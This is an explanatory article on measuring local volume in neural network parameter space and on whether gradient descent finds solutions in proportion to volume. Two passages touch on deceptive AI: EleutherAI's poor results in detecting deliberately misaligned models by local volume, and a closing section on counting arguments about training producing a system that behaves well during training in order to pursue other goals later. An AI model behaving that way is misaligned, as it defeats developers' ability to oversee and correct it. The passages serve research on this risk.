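One experiment compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones. Poisoned training adds a second term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples, so the network learns to fit the training data but do badly on other data. On photographs of house numbers, both kinds of network classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. Using 3,000 directions per network and a loss cutoff of 0.1, the estimated volume of the region around networks that did well on test images was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around those that did badly.

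The gap in volume is enormous because the radius is raised to the power d, the number of parameters. A 9% difference in radius is enough to produce it in a network with 269,722 parameters, the reported size of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR10.

### Why random directions mislead

The radial formula is exact if we average over all directions, but a sample of thousands is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with 500,000 semi-axes of length 1 and 500,000 of length 100. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of those lengths.

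For an ellipsoid with half-lengths R_i, the radius in direction u satisfies

1/r(u)² = u1²/R1² + … + ud²/Rd².

In a million dimensions, a random direction has almost exactly half of its squared length along the short axes. So 1/r² is very close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10,000, and r is about 1.41. The typical direction gives the volume of a ball of radius 1.41, when the correct radius is 10. This estimate is too small by a factor of (10/1.41)^1,000,000, or about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

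The average over all directions is still right because it includes extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes. About one direction in 10^849,500 has a radius near 71, and these directions contain nearly all of the volume.

This can't be detected from the spread of the samples. In the example, r^d typically varies by about 300 orders of magnitude from one direction to the next, and the largest of 3,000 samples is only about 1,100 orders of magnitude above the typical one. (An appendix to Scherlis and Belrose's paper gives a much larger spread for the logarithm of the estimate, but its formula appears to contain an extra factor of d in the variance.) The samples vary more in real networks, which have a few directions of extreme curvature.

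For a bowl-shaped loss, the typical radius depends on the average of the curvatures, while the volume depends on their product. The radial estimator therefore mostly measures average sharpness, and it would give a ball of radius 1.41 the same estimate as the ellipsoid. If the error per dimension stayed the same, the total error for 269,722 parameters would be about 229,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues' gap of 10,000 is good evidence that poisoned networks are sharper on average, but differences in shape could be large enough to reverse the order of the true volumes.

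### A bound in one direction

These errors nearly always make the volume too small. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k or more with probability at most 1/k. The chance that it is too large by 100 orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^100. It can easily be too small by any amount. (This assumes that step 2 finds the first point where the cost crosses the cutoff. A search that checks only some points along the line could jump over a ridge.)

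The estimated bits are therefore almost certainly at least the true bits for the region. If the region lies inside the solution set, the true bits are at least B(ε). Both errors make the score too high, so they can't cancel. Comparisons between two networks can still be wrong, because the score may be too high by a larger amount for one than for the other.

Since larger volume estimates are almost always more accurate, we can compare methods without knowing the true volume. Scherlis and Belrose used this to improve the choice of directions. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, which stretches it towards directions that are likely to be flat. Let v = Pu, and let v̂ be the unit vector in the direction of v. If P has determinant 1, the estimator

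V = ω_d × E[(r(v̂)/|v|)^d]

is still right on average, because dividing by |v|^d corrects for the uneven choice of directions.

In the example, the ideal P multiplies the short axes by 1/10 and the long ones by 10. Then |v| is about 7.1 and r(v̂) is about 71, so every sample gives a radius of 10. A weaker preconditioner, with factors of 1/√10 and √10, gives a typical radius of 4.45, so the volume estimate is still too low by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

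For large networks, they build P from the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the optimiser Adam already stores. A weight with small gradients probably has little effect on the loss. Since they measure volume with the initialisation distribution, they add up the Gaussian density along each line, from the trained network to the edge of the region, instead of raising the radius to the power d.

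### What the estimates found

Scherlis and Belrose tested three networks, mostly with a KL cutoff of 0.01 nats:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs for the KL divergence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images | Some preconditioners raise the estimate greatly |
| ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier, on CIFAR10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images | The poisoned network ends with a smaller volume |
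| Pythia 31M | 30.5 million | 10,926 tokens of text | Probability of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) |

On the digits network, preconditioners based on the diagonal of the Hessian, or on Adam's squared gradients, did much better than plain random directions. The full Hessian hardly helped, although it would be ideal if the region were an exact ellipsoid. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the directions with the least curvature at the trained network are slightly misaligned with those in which the region extends furthest. Even in this small network, the final estimate almost equalled the largest single sample.

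The poisoned ConvNeXt had a larger volume than the ordinary one for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when its loss on ordinary held-out images and its loss on the poison set began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first simply slows learning and later forces the network to learn something more complicated. They measured the final difference in volume on held-out images and on clean training images, so the method can detect it without access to the poison set. When they used plain random directions, one outlying sample dominated the estimate for the ordinary network, but the preconditioned estimates ranked the two networks the same way.

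For Pythia, the volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly and roughly exponentially, so each equal stretch of training after the initial drop added about the same number of bits.

### Can 39 bits per parameter be right?

The estimate for Pythia is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the 30,494,720 parameters listed in EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*, the official description of the model. That many bits would fill about 150 MB, which is more than the weights take to store. The weights file in Analytics Club at ETH Zürich's *pythia-31m*, a copy with 32-bit weights, is 122 MB, and EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* uses 16-bit weights, which take half as much space. It is odd that specifying the model approximately should take more bits than writing it out exactly.

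This isn't a contradiction, because a code based on the initialisation distribution wastes bits on weights that have grown. If a weight w has to lie within a narrow interval of width Δ, it costs

log2(σ√(2π)/Δ) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

The first term is the penalty for precision, and the second is for distance from the centre of the Gaussian. We can check whether either term is large enough.

If the weights had kept their initial size, the second term would average 0.72 bits. Precision would then have to account for about 38 bits, which requires an interval of 7 × 10^−12 σ. Neighbouring 16-bit values differ by about a thousandth of the weight, which is roughly a hundred million times the width of that interval, so storing the weights in 16 bits would ruin the model.

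Typical 16-bit rounding errors probably change the model's behaviour by less than 0.01 nats, since EleutherAI distributes it in a 16-bit format. If so, most of the rounding cell around the trained weights lies in the region of similar behaviour, and the true score is at most about 13 or 14 bits per parameter, provided the weights haven't grown. Growth could raise this to 39 bits only if the root-mean-square weight were over six times its initial standard deviation. Unless the weights grew that much, most of the 39-bit figure is error.

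The estimator certainly counts some precision that the network doesn't need. The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and each has its own 256 input weights, separate from the weights that produce the output. The test text contains at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 10 million input weights, a third of the model, can't affect the measured KL divergence and should add nothing to the count. But the estimator moves in random directions, which change these weights together with all the others, and it stops when changes to the weights that matter bring the divergence to the cutoff. It therefore counts precision for the unused weights too. Preconditioning reduces this excess by an unknown amount.

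Another error arises from measuring outwards from the trained network, which isn't at the centre of the Gaussian. If no weight had any effect, the region would be the whole parameter space, with probability 1 and a score of 0 bits. But a random direction from the trained network is almost perpendicular to the line back to the centre, so the network's distance from the centre lowers the density all along that direction. If the weights have their usual initial size, nearly every direction gives a probability of about e^(−d/2), or 0.72 bits per parameter. Directions that point back towards the centre would correct the average, but they are too rare ever to be sampled. If the weights had grown to six times their initial size, this error alone would be 26 bits per parameter.

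A third check uses a very loose cutoff of 10 nats. An untrained language model gives almost the same probability to each of the 50,304 tokens, so the KL divergence from the trained model to it is about ln 50,304, or 10.8 nats, minus the average entropy of the trained model's predictions. If that entropy is more than about 0.8 nats, as we would expect of a small language model, nearly every random network is within the cutoff and the score should be close to zero. Yet if the estimates follow the trend that Scherlis and Belrose report for other cutoffs, the estimated score is still about a billion bits.

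Some of those random networks may lie outside the star domain, if the straight line to them crosses a ridge. Straight lines can also miss much of a basin of attraction, which is the set of all starting points from which a system settles into a given state. *Basins with tentacles* (2021) found that, in oscillator systems, most of a basin lay outside the boundary that local perturbations identified, and lines from the final state repeatedly left the basin and came back. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) proves that, in a large system of this kind, the share of a randomly directed line that lies in each basin matches that basin's share of the volume. It is unknown whether low-loss regions of neural networks have similar tentacles.

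Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. Their software's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, warns that the software "can lead to dramatic underestimates of basin size". It also describes an unfinished successor that would use thermodynamic integration, a slower but more precise method. The safest reading of the Pythia figure is that specifying the region takes at most about 1.2 billion bits, and probably far fewer.

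### The slope of d/2

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the log of the estimated volume rose linearly with the log of the cutoff, with a slope consistent with d/2. ConvNeXt gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10^−5 and 10^−2 nats. This slope is the learning coefficient λ in the volume law, and its maximum is d/2. Studies of training loss have found much lower values of λ.

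One of their two explanations is that KL divergence has fewer flat directions than training loss, because moving between two equally good but different networks changes the KL divergence but not the loss. This could raise the slope, but not to d/2, because the 10 million unused input weights don't affect the KL divergence. For a quadratic cost, the true slope for Pythia is therefore at most 10.2 million, while d/2 is 15.2 million.

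The other explanation, that the Gaussian limits how much volume flat directions can contribute, does not account for a higher slope. A direction that is flat across the whole Gaussian contributes the same amount at every cutoff, which lowers the slope.

A simpler explanation is that the estimator produces this slope by construction. If the cost function is quadratic, the radius in every direction that isn't completely flat is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, so r^d is proportional to the cutoff to the power d/2. This holds even if only one weight in a hundred affects the cost. The slope would fall only if the sampled lines reached the edge of the Gaussian, and in a large network the weights that affect the cost end the lines long before that. Preconditioning changes the sampled directions but not the square-root scaling. The measured slope is therefore evidence that the cost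 is roughly quadratic along the sampled lines, and it doesn't conflict with a small λ.

### Later uses of local volume

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* applied the radial estimator to networks trained on different amounts of data, using 500 directions for each network. Adding incorrectly labelled examples made the volume smaller, as Huang and colleagues had found, and even about 3% extra made a noticeable difference. Adding correctly labelled examples also made it smaller. With volume measured by the loss on 60 MNIST images, a network trained on only those 60 had a much larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other. A small volume can therefore go with either worse or better generalisation, depending on what made it small.

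In the basic network trained on MNIST images, the largest radius shrank in proportion to the number of training examples to the power −0.18, over three orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the data shortened the radius by 12%, or 0.18 bits per parameter. In a task that involved computing remainders, the volume also shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while the training loss hardly changed and the test accuracy rose greatly.

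The paper argues that the estimator's errors don't matter when the differences between networks are larger than those errors, and it finds the same trends with only 50 directions. But agreement between 50 and 500 directions is weak evidence of accuracy, because in high dimensions both samples miss the same rare directions. The results are more convincing as comparisons of average sharpness than as comparisons of volume.

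EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did their work, later tried to use local volume. It first measured the volumes of untrained networks, expecting deeper networks and larger weights to give more complex functions and so smaller volumes, but found no such pattern. When the group trained networks on modular addition, volumes generally fell, but networks with two different kinds of unit had similar volumes even though they learned differently. The final volumes did not seem to correlate well with how the networks learned.

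EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could identify language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. On average, these models were slightly less sensitive to changes in their weights than ordinary models, the opposite of what the group had expected, and local volume separated the two groups of models poorly. It also did badly at detecting anomalous inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, treating a small volume as a sign of an anomaly scored 0.38, while the best method based on the network's internal activity scored 0.76. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue this line of research, and turned to studying how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

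## Whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume

A region's volume gives the probability that parameters chosen at random land in it, but gradient descent doesn't choose parameters at random. If trained networks are distributed over the solution set like random solutions, B(ε) accounts for all the selection that training applies. Otherwise, B(ε) leaves out training's preference for some solutions over others, which KL(π‖μS) measures.

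### Volume and density

Take two regions of the solution set, A and C. The odds that training ends in A rather than C are

π(A)/π(C) = [μ0(A)/μ0(C)] × [ρ(A)/ρ(C)],

where ρ(A) = π(A)/μ0(A) is how many times more often training ends in A than a random draw lands there. The first factor is the volume ratio and the second is the density ratio. For example, if A is 1,000 times larger than C but training is 50 times denser in C, training ends in A 20 times as often.

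This equation holds for any algorithm. The volume hypothesis adds a claim about the density ratio, which comes in several strengths:

- In the strong form, the density ratio is 1 for every pair of regions in the solution set, so trained networks have the same distribution as random solutions.
- In the between-basin form, the density ratio is 1 when A and C are whole basins, but training may favour some parts of a basin over others.
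- In the weaker form, the density ratio can be far from 1, but volumes differ so much that the larger region usually wins anyway.

None of these implies that trained networks generalise. That also requires most of the solution set to consist of networks that do well on new data. Pakman and colleagues call this claim the "volume hypothesis", and point out that studies of local volume use the term for a claim about basins of low training loss. They also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set, so they prefer to start from the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions.

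### Two valleys

Suppose we draw a single weight w uniformly between −5 and 15, and the loss is the smaller of w² and 100(w − 11)². The loss has a wide valley at 0 and a narrow one at 11. At a loss threshold of 0.01, the wide valley contains the solutions from −0.1 to 0.1 and the narrow one those from 10.99 to 11.01, so the wide valley has 10 times the volume.

With very small steps, gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. The ridge between the valleys is at w = 10, so the three quarters of starting points that are below 10 end in the wide valley and the rest in the narrow one. The odds of ending in the wide valley are therefore 3 to 1, and the density ratio is 0.3. Even the between-basin form fails here, because the width of a valley near its floor doesn't determine how many starting points lead to it.

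Larger steps have the opposite effect. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a number called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, a step in the wide valley multiplies the weight's distance from the valley floor by 0.9, while a step in the narrow valley multiplies it by −9, so the weight soon leaves the narrow valley. Almost every run then ends in the wide valley, whereas random sampling would land there only 91% of the time.

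The strong form of the claim fails at either learning rate. If training continues long enough, it ends at the exact floor of a valley, whereas random solutions are spread over the whole interval. This difference may not matter in practice if every parameter setting in the interval produces the same labels.

Adding noise to gradient descent can make it find solutions in proportion to their volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers gradient descent with Gaussian noise, which in the long run visits each minimum in proportion to its evidence, a volume weighted by how well the parameter settings fit the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because it computes each step from a small batch of examples, but it would match this behaviour only if its noise had the same strength everywhere in parameter space and in every direction.

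It would also require enough time to move between valleys. To leave the narrow valley in the example, the weight has to climb to a loss of 100. If the noise is weak enough to keep the average loss near 0.01, the waiting time contains a factor of about e^5,000. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it. This can spread the results within one valley without changing the odds of ending up in each valley.

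### Comparing functions

Real networks have many more dimensions, and their volumes may differ by far more than a factor of ten. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training then follows volume. Their regions were sets of parameter settings that compute the same function:

1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped once the network classified all the training images correctly.
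2. They repeated this a million times from random starting points, and recorded the labels that each trained network gave to 100 test images. Two networks counted as computing the same function if all 100 labels agreed.
3. They estimated how often random solutions would give each set of labels, using a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide random network.

There are about 10^30 possible functions (ways to label the test images), but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random solutions.

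A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, whereas the earlier estimate of 0.21 bits per label for a similar task implies that B(0) is about 2,100 bits. If the agreement extends to the rest of the function, B misses very little.

But labels on 100 test images describe a function only coarsely. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a set of labels was close to the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. The agreement may therefore mostly mean that trained and random networks tend to misclassify the same few images. The random solutions also came from an approximation to an infinitely wide network, rather than from the network they trained.

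In their experiments with Adam and a cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Batch size doesn't affect the volume of any function, so the change must come from the density ratio.

The discrepancy was larger when 20% of the training labels were randomised. On 50 test images, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random solutions. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. Here, the bias that training added to the effect of volume made generalisation worse.

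Mingard and colleagues explain both results by comparing the volume of a function with the size of its basin of attraction under training. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes will probably have larger basins. With random labels, the volumes are more similar, so other influences on training matter more. This explanation supports the weaker form of the hypothesis, but implies that it should fail on tasks where the solutions have similar volumes.

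### Guessing until the data fit

Several later studies sampled the weights of finite networks directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by Guess and Check, which draws weights uniformly at random until the network fits the training data. When there were few training examples, these networks had about the same test accuracy as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation doesn't require the biases specific to gradient descent, and proposed that good solutions occupy larger volumes of parameter space.

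*Loss Landscapes are all you need* also tests other methods that don't use gradients, such as pattern search. Its slides include comparisons with ten classes and up to 1,000 training examples. But pattern search improves a network through a series of trial moves, so it needn't find solutions in proportion to their volume either. Its success shows that networks can generalise without gradients, but not that volume determines which solutions training finds.

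*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues still hold with a squared-error loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. It attributes the results to how the weights determine the function, rather than to the shape of the loss. Bad solutions exist in ordinary networks too, but uniform sampling of the weights rarely finds them.

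*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, by Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, challenged the comparison with SGD. Chiang and colleagues started training from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In their networks, these weights produce very large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero as soon as the predicted labels are right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stops close to the first solution it reaches.

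Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, and 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With smaller, more usual starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same. Rescaling a layer's weights changes neither the labels nor B(0), so the score can't reflect the nearly 13-point difference between the two versions of SGD.

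They then started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks were much like those SGD reaches from ordinary starting points. This is good evidence against the strong form. After SGD enters the solution set, it keeps moving towards networks whose decision boundaries lie further from the data.

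An accuracy gap gives only a lower bound on how many bits B misses. A random network classifies a random image correctly 96.3% of the time after SGD and 82.8% of the time after Guess and Check. The KL divergence between two coins with these biases is 0.13 bits, and the divergence between the two distributions of networks must be at least this large. It could be much larger, but we can't tell from the average accuracies alone.

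Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training examples from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR10. They collected 100 perfect fits for each method and training set, and repeated this with four training sets:

| Change to the network | SGD | Random solutions | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Test accuracy improves | Little change in test accuracy | About the same |
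| More depth | Test accuracy stays the same or falls | Test accuracy falls | Lower |

They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, since random solutions don't share it. The harm from depth comes mostly from the architecture, because it affects both SGD and random solutions. Adding depth also increases B(0), while adding width barely changes it, even though SGD finds better networks when they are wider.

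### Adding training data

Other experiments seemed to support the volume hypothesis. Zhang found that typical low-loss solutions of the small spiral task had very high test accuracy. Yang and colleagues then applied their molecular dynamics method, which simulates physical motion, to a wider range of tasks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common solutions at low training loss often generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

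Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein's experiments used very little training data, while Yang and colleagues' used much more. To study the range in between, they ran the Wang–Landau method on binary networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes. For each network, they found the most common test accuracy among perfect fits. They then trained networks with binary weights by gradient descent (GD), which uses all the training images at every step, and by SGD in small batches.

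For the base network on MNIST, the typical random solution had a test accuracy of 28.5% with 30 images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table gives the advantage of each training method over random solutions, in percentage points:

| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
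| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage falls in all 12 comparisons from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600, it falls in eight and rises in four, though the rises are small compared with the reported spread of the trained accuracies. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

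The trend is less clear if we compare errors instead of accuracies. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in percentage points still shrank, because both methods improved. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio of errors fell instead, from 1.7 to 1.4.

The advantage may not shrink when measured in bits either. The curves of log volume against test accuracy became more sharply peaked as the training set grew. If such a curve is roughly a parabola, the difference in log volume between its peak and a trained network is proportional to the curvature times the square of the accuracy gap, so halving the gap while quadrupling the curvature leaves the number of bits unchanged. If the accuracies of random solutions followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a gap of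 13.5 points would correspond to a density about 131 bits below the peak.

The published curves cover gaps of up to ten points. For larger gaps, they can't show whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume, because nobody has measured how much of parameter space contains networks as accurate as the trained ones.

Theory also predicts that random solutions should improve with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw weights uniformly from a bounded box and keep a setting if its outputs come within a tolerance τ of every training label. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d approximates the true function to within τ/2. A random solution of width W and depth D then misses the true function by more than τ on a fraction of new inputs that is at most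 about

wdWD/n,

where n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. The full network has roughly W²D weights, so the bound is much better than one based on counting them all when w and d are small.

With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network inside the large one would have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang let each weight of the copy vary within a small interval and show that the function barely changes. The general bound grows with the small network's depth because later layers can amplify small changes in earlier ones.

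The bound also holds when an adversary changes m of the labels by a bounded amount, with wD + m in place of wD. Random solutions can therefore fit some wrong labels and still do well elsewhere. Like the earlier theorem, this result doesn't cover gradient descent.

### Minima from larger datasets

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (November 2025) examines why training on a small dataset doesn't find the better networks that come from training on larger datasets, even though those networks also fit the small dataset.

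The earlier MNIST figures suggest that training misses these networks because their local volumes, measured by the loss on the small dataset, are much smaller. The pattern was the same on CIFAR10, where a fully connected network reached 19.7% test accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data and 52.8% after training on all of it. A network's volume shrank quickly when the researchers added examples it hadn't been trained on, often because its loss rose above the threshold. The network trained on the larger dataset then had the largest volume.

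The score offers a simple account of this pattern. Suppose a perfect fit to a small dataset takes B1 bits and a perfect fit to a larger one that contains it takes B2 bits. A random solution to the small dataset then also fits the larger one with probability

2^−(B2 − B1).

At 0.21 bits per label, 10,000 additional images would add about 2,100 bits, so volume-proportional sampling on the small dataset would practically never find a network that fits them all.

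On two other tasks, however, separating the arms of a spiral and calculating remainders modulo 97, the networks from larger datasets sometimes had larger volumes than those that training found. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that there may be many small minima of the kind that training finds, which would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis. For example, a million minima of volume 1 together fill a thousand times as much space as one minimum of volume 1,000. But the paper doesn't count the minima, and without a count, the volumes around individual networks can neither confirm nor refute the between-basin form.

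The differences between datasets in these two tasks were also no larger than those between random seeds. As the previous section explained, the radial estimator mostly measures average sharpness, so even the clear results for images don't establish the ratio of the true volumes.

Training with smaller batches or with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks regions where the worst nearby loss is low, produced larger volumes and better test accuracy.

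### Why the comparisons disagree

The direct comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | How the random solutions were found | Training data | Random accuracy | Trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Gaussian process | 10,000 images, two classes | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Peleg and Hein | Guess and Check | 16 images, two classes | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| Pakman and colleagues, base network | Wang–Landau, binary weights | 30 MNIST images, ten classes | 28.5% | 58.7% with GD |
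| Pakman and colleagues, base network | Wang–Landau, binary weights | 600 MNIST images, ten classes | 75.0% | 88.5% with GD |

The amount of data is the best-supported explanation. Besides the results in the table, Mingard and colleagues found that the function probabilities agreed more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Pakman and colleagues also varied the amount of data within their own experiments, so other differences between the two studies can't account for these trends. But the accuracy gap would be expected to close partly anyway, because the gap between any two methods shrinks as both approach perfect accuracy.

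The loss threshold may matter too. Guess and Check and the experiments by Pakman and colleagues accept any network with no training errors, even if its decision boundaries almost touch the training points. Yang and colleagues required a low training loss, which can exclude many such networks. This stricter threshold may be part of why random solutions do better in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Pakman and colleagues used the zero-error threshold in their main comparison, so their results don't rule this out.

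Pakman and colleagues report that wider networks have better random solutions, while Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to them. These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Pakman and colleagues' wider network improved random accuracy over the base network by at most 2.4 points, and was 0.1 points worse in one of the six cases. With 300 or 600 images, SGD also had a larger advantage over random sampling in the wider network than in the base network on both datasets. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits more from width than random sampling does.

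The scale of the starting weights clearly explains why Peleg and Hein's results conflict with those of Chiang and colleagues. The effect of binary weights is harder to assess, because training them requires a modified version of gradient descent and the results might not carry over to ordinary networks. The three sampling methods also have different weaknesses, and no study has compared them all on the same network and data.

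Together, the comparisons rule out the strong form as a general law and give some support to the weaker form on image tasks with correct labels. They don't include large language models, for which the direct methods are far too slow.

### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

A similar question arises in the dispute over whether training is likely to produce a deceptive AI system, one that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. One argument that it is likely is that far more possible goals would lead a system to behave this way than would make it want what its developers intend. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, objects that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks never generalise, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. The alignment researcher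 Evan Hubinger replied that we should count the ways of implementing each function instead of the functions themselves. The two counts can differ enormously, because one function may fill more of parameter space than a million others combined. Even the right volume ratio would give only the first factor in the odds, and training could favour either kind of system through the density ratio. Nobody has measured either ratio for deceptive and honest systems. EleutherAI tried to identify deliberately misaligned models by their local volume, but this separated them poorly from ordinary ones, which gives little reason to assume that the volume ratio strongly favours either side.
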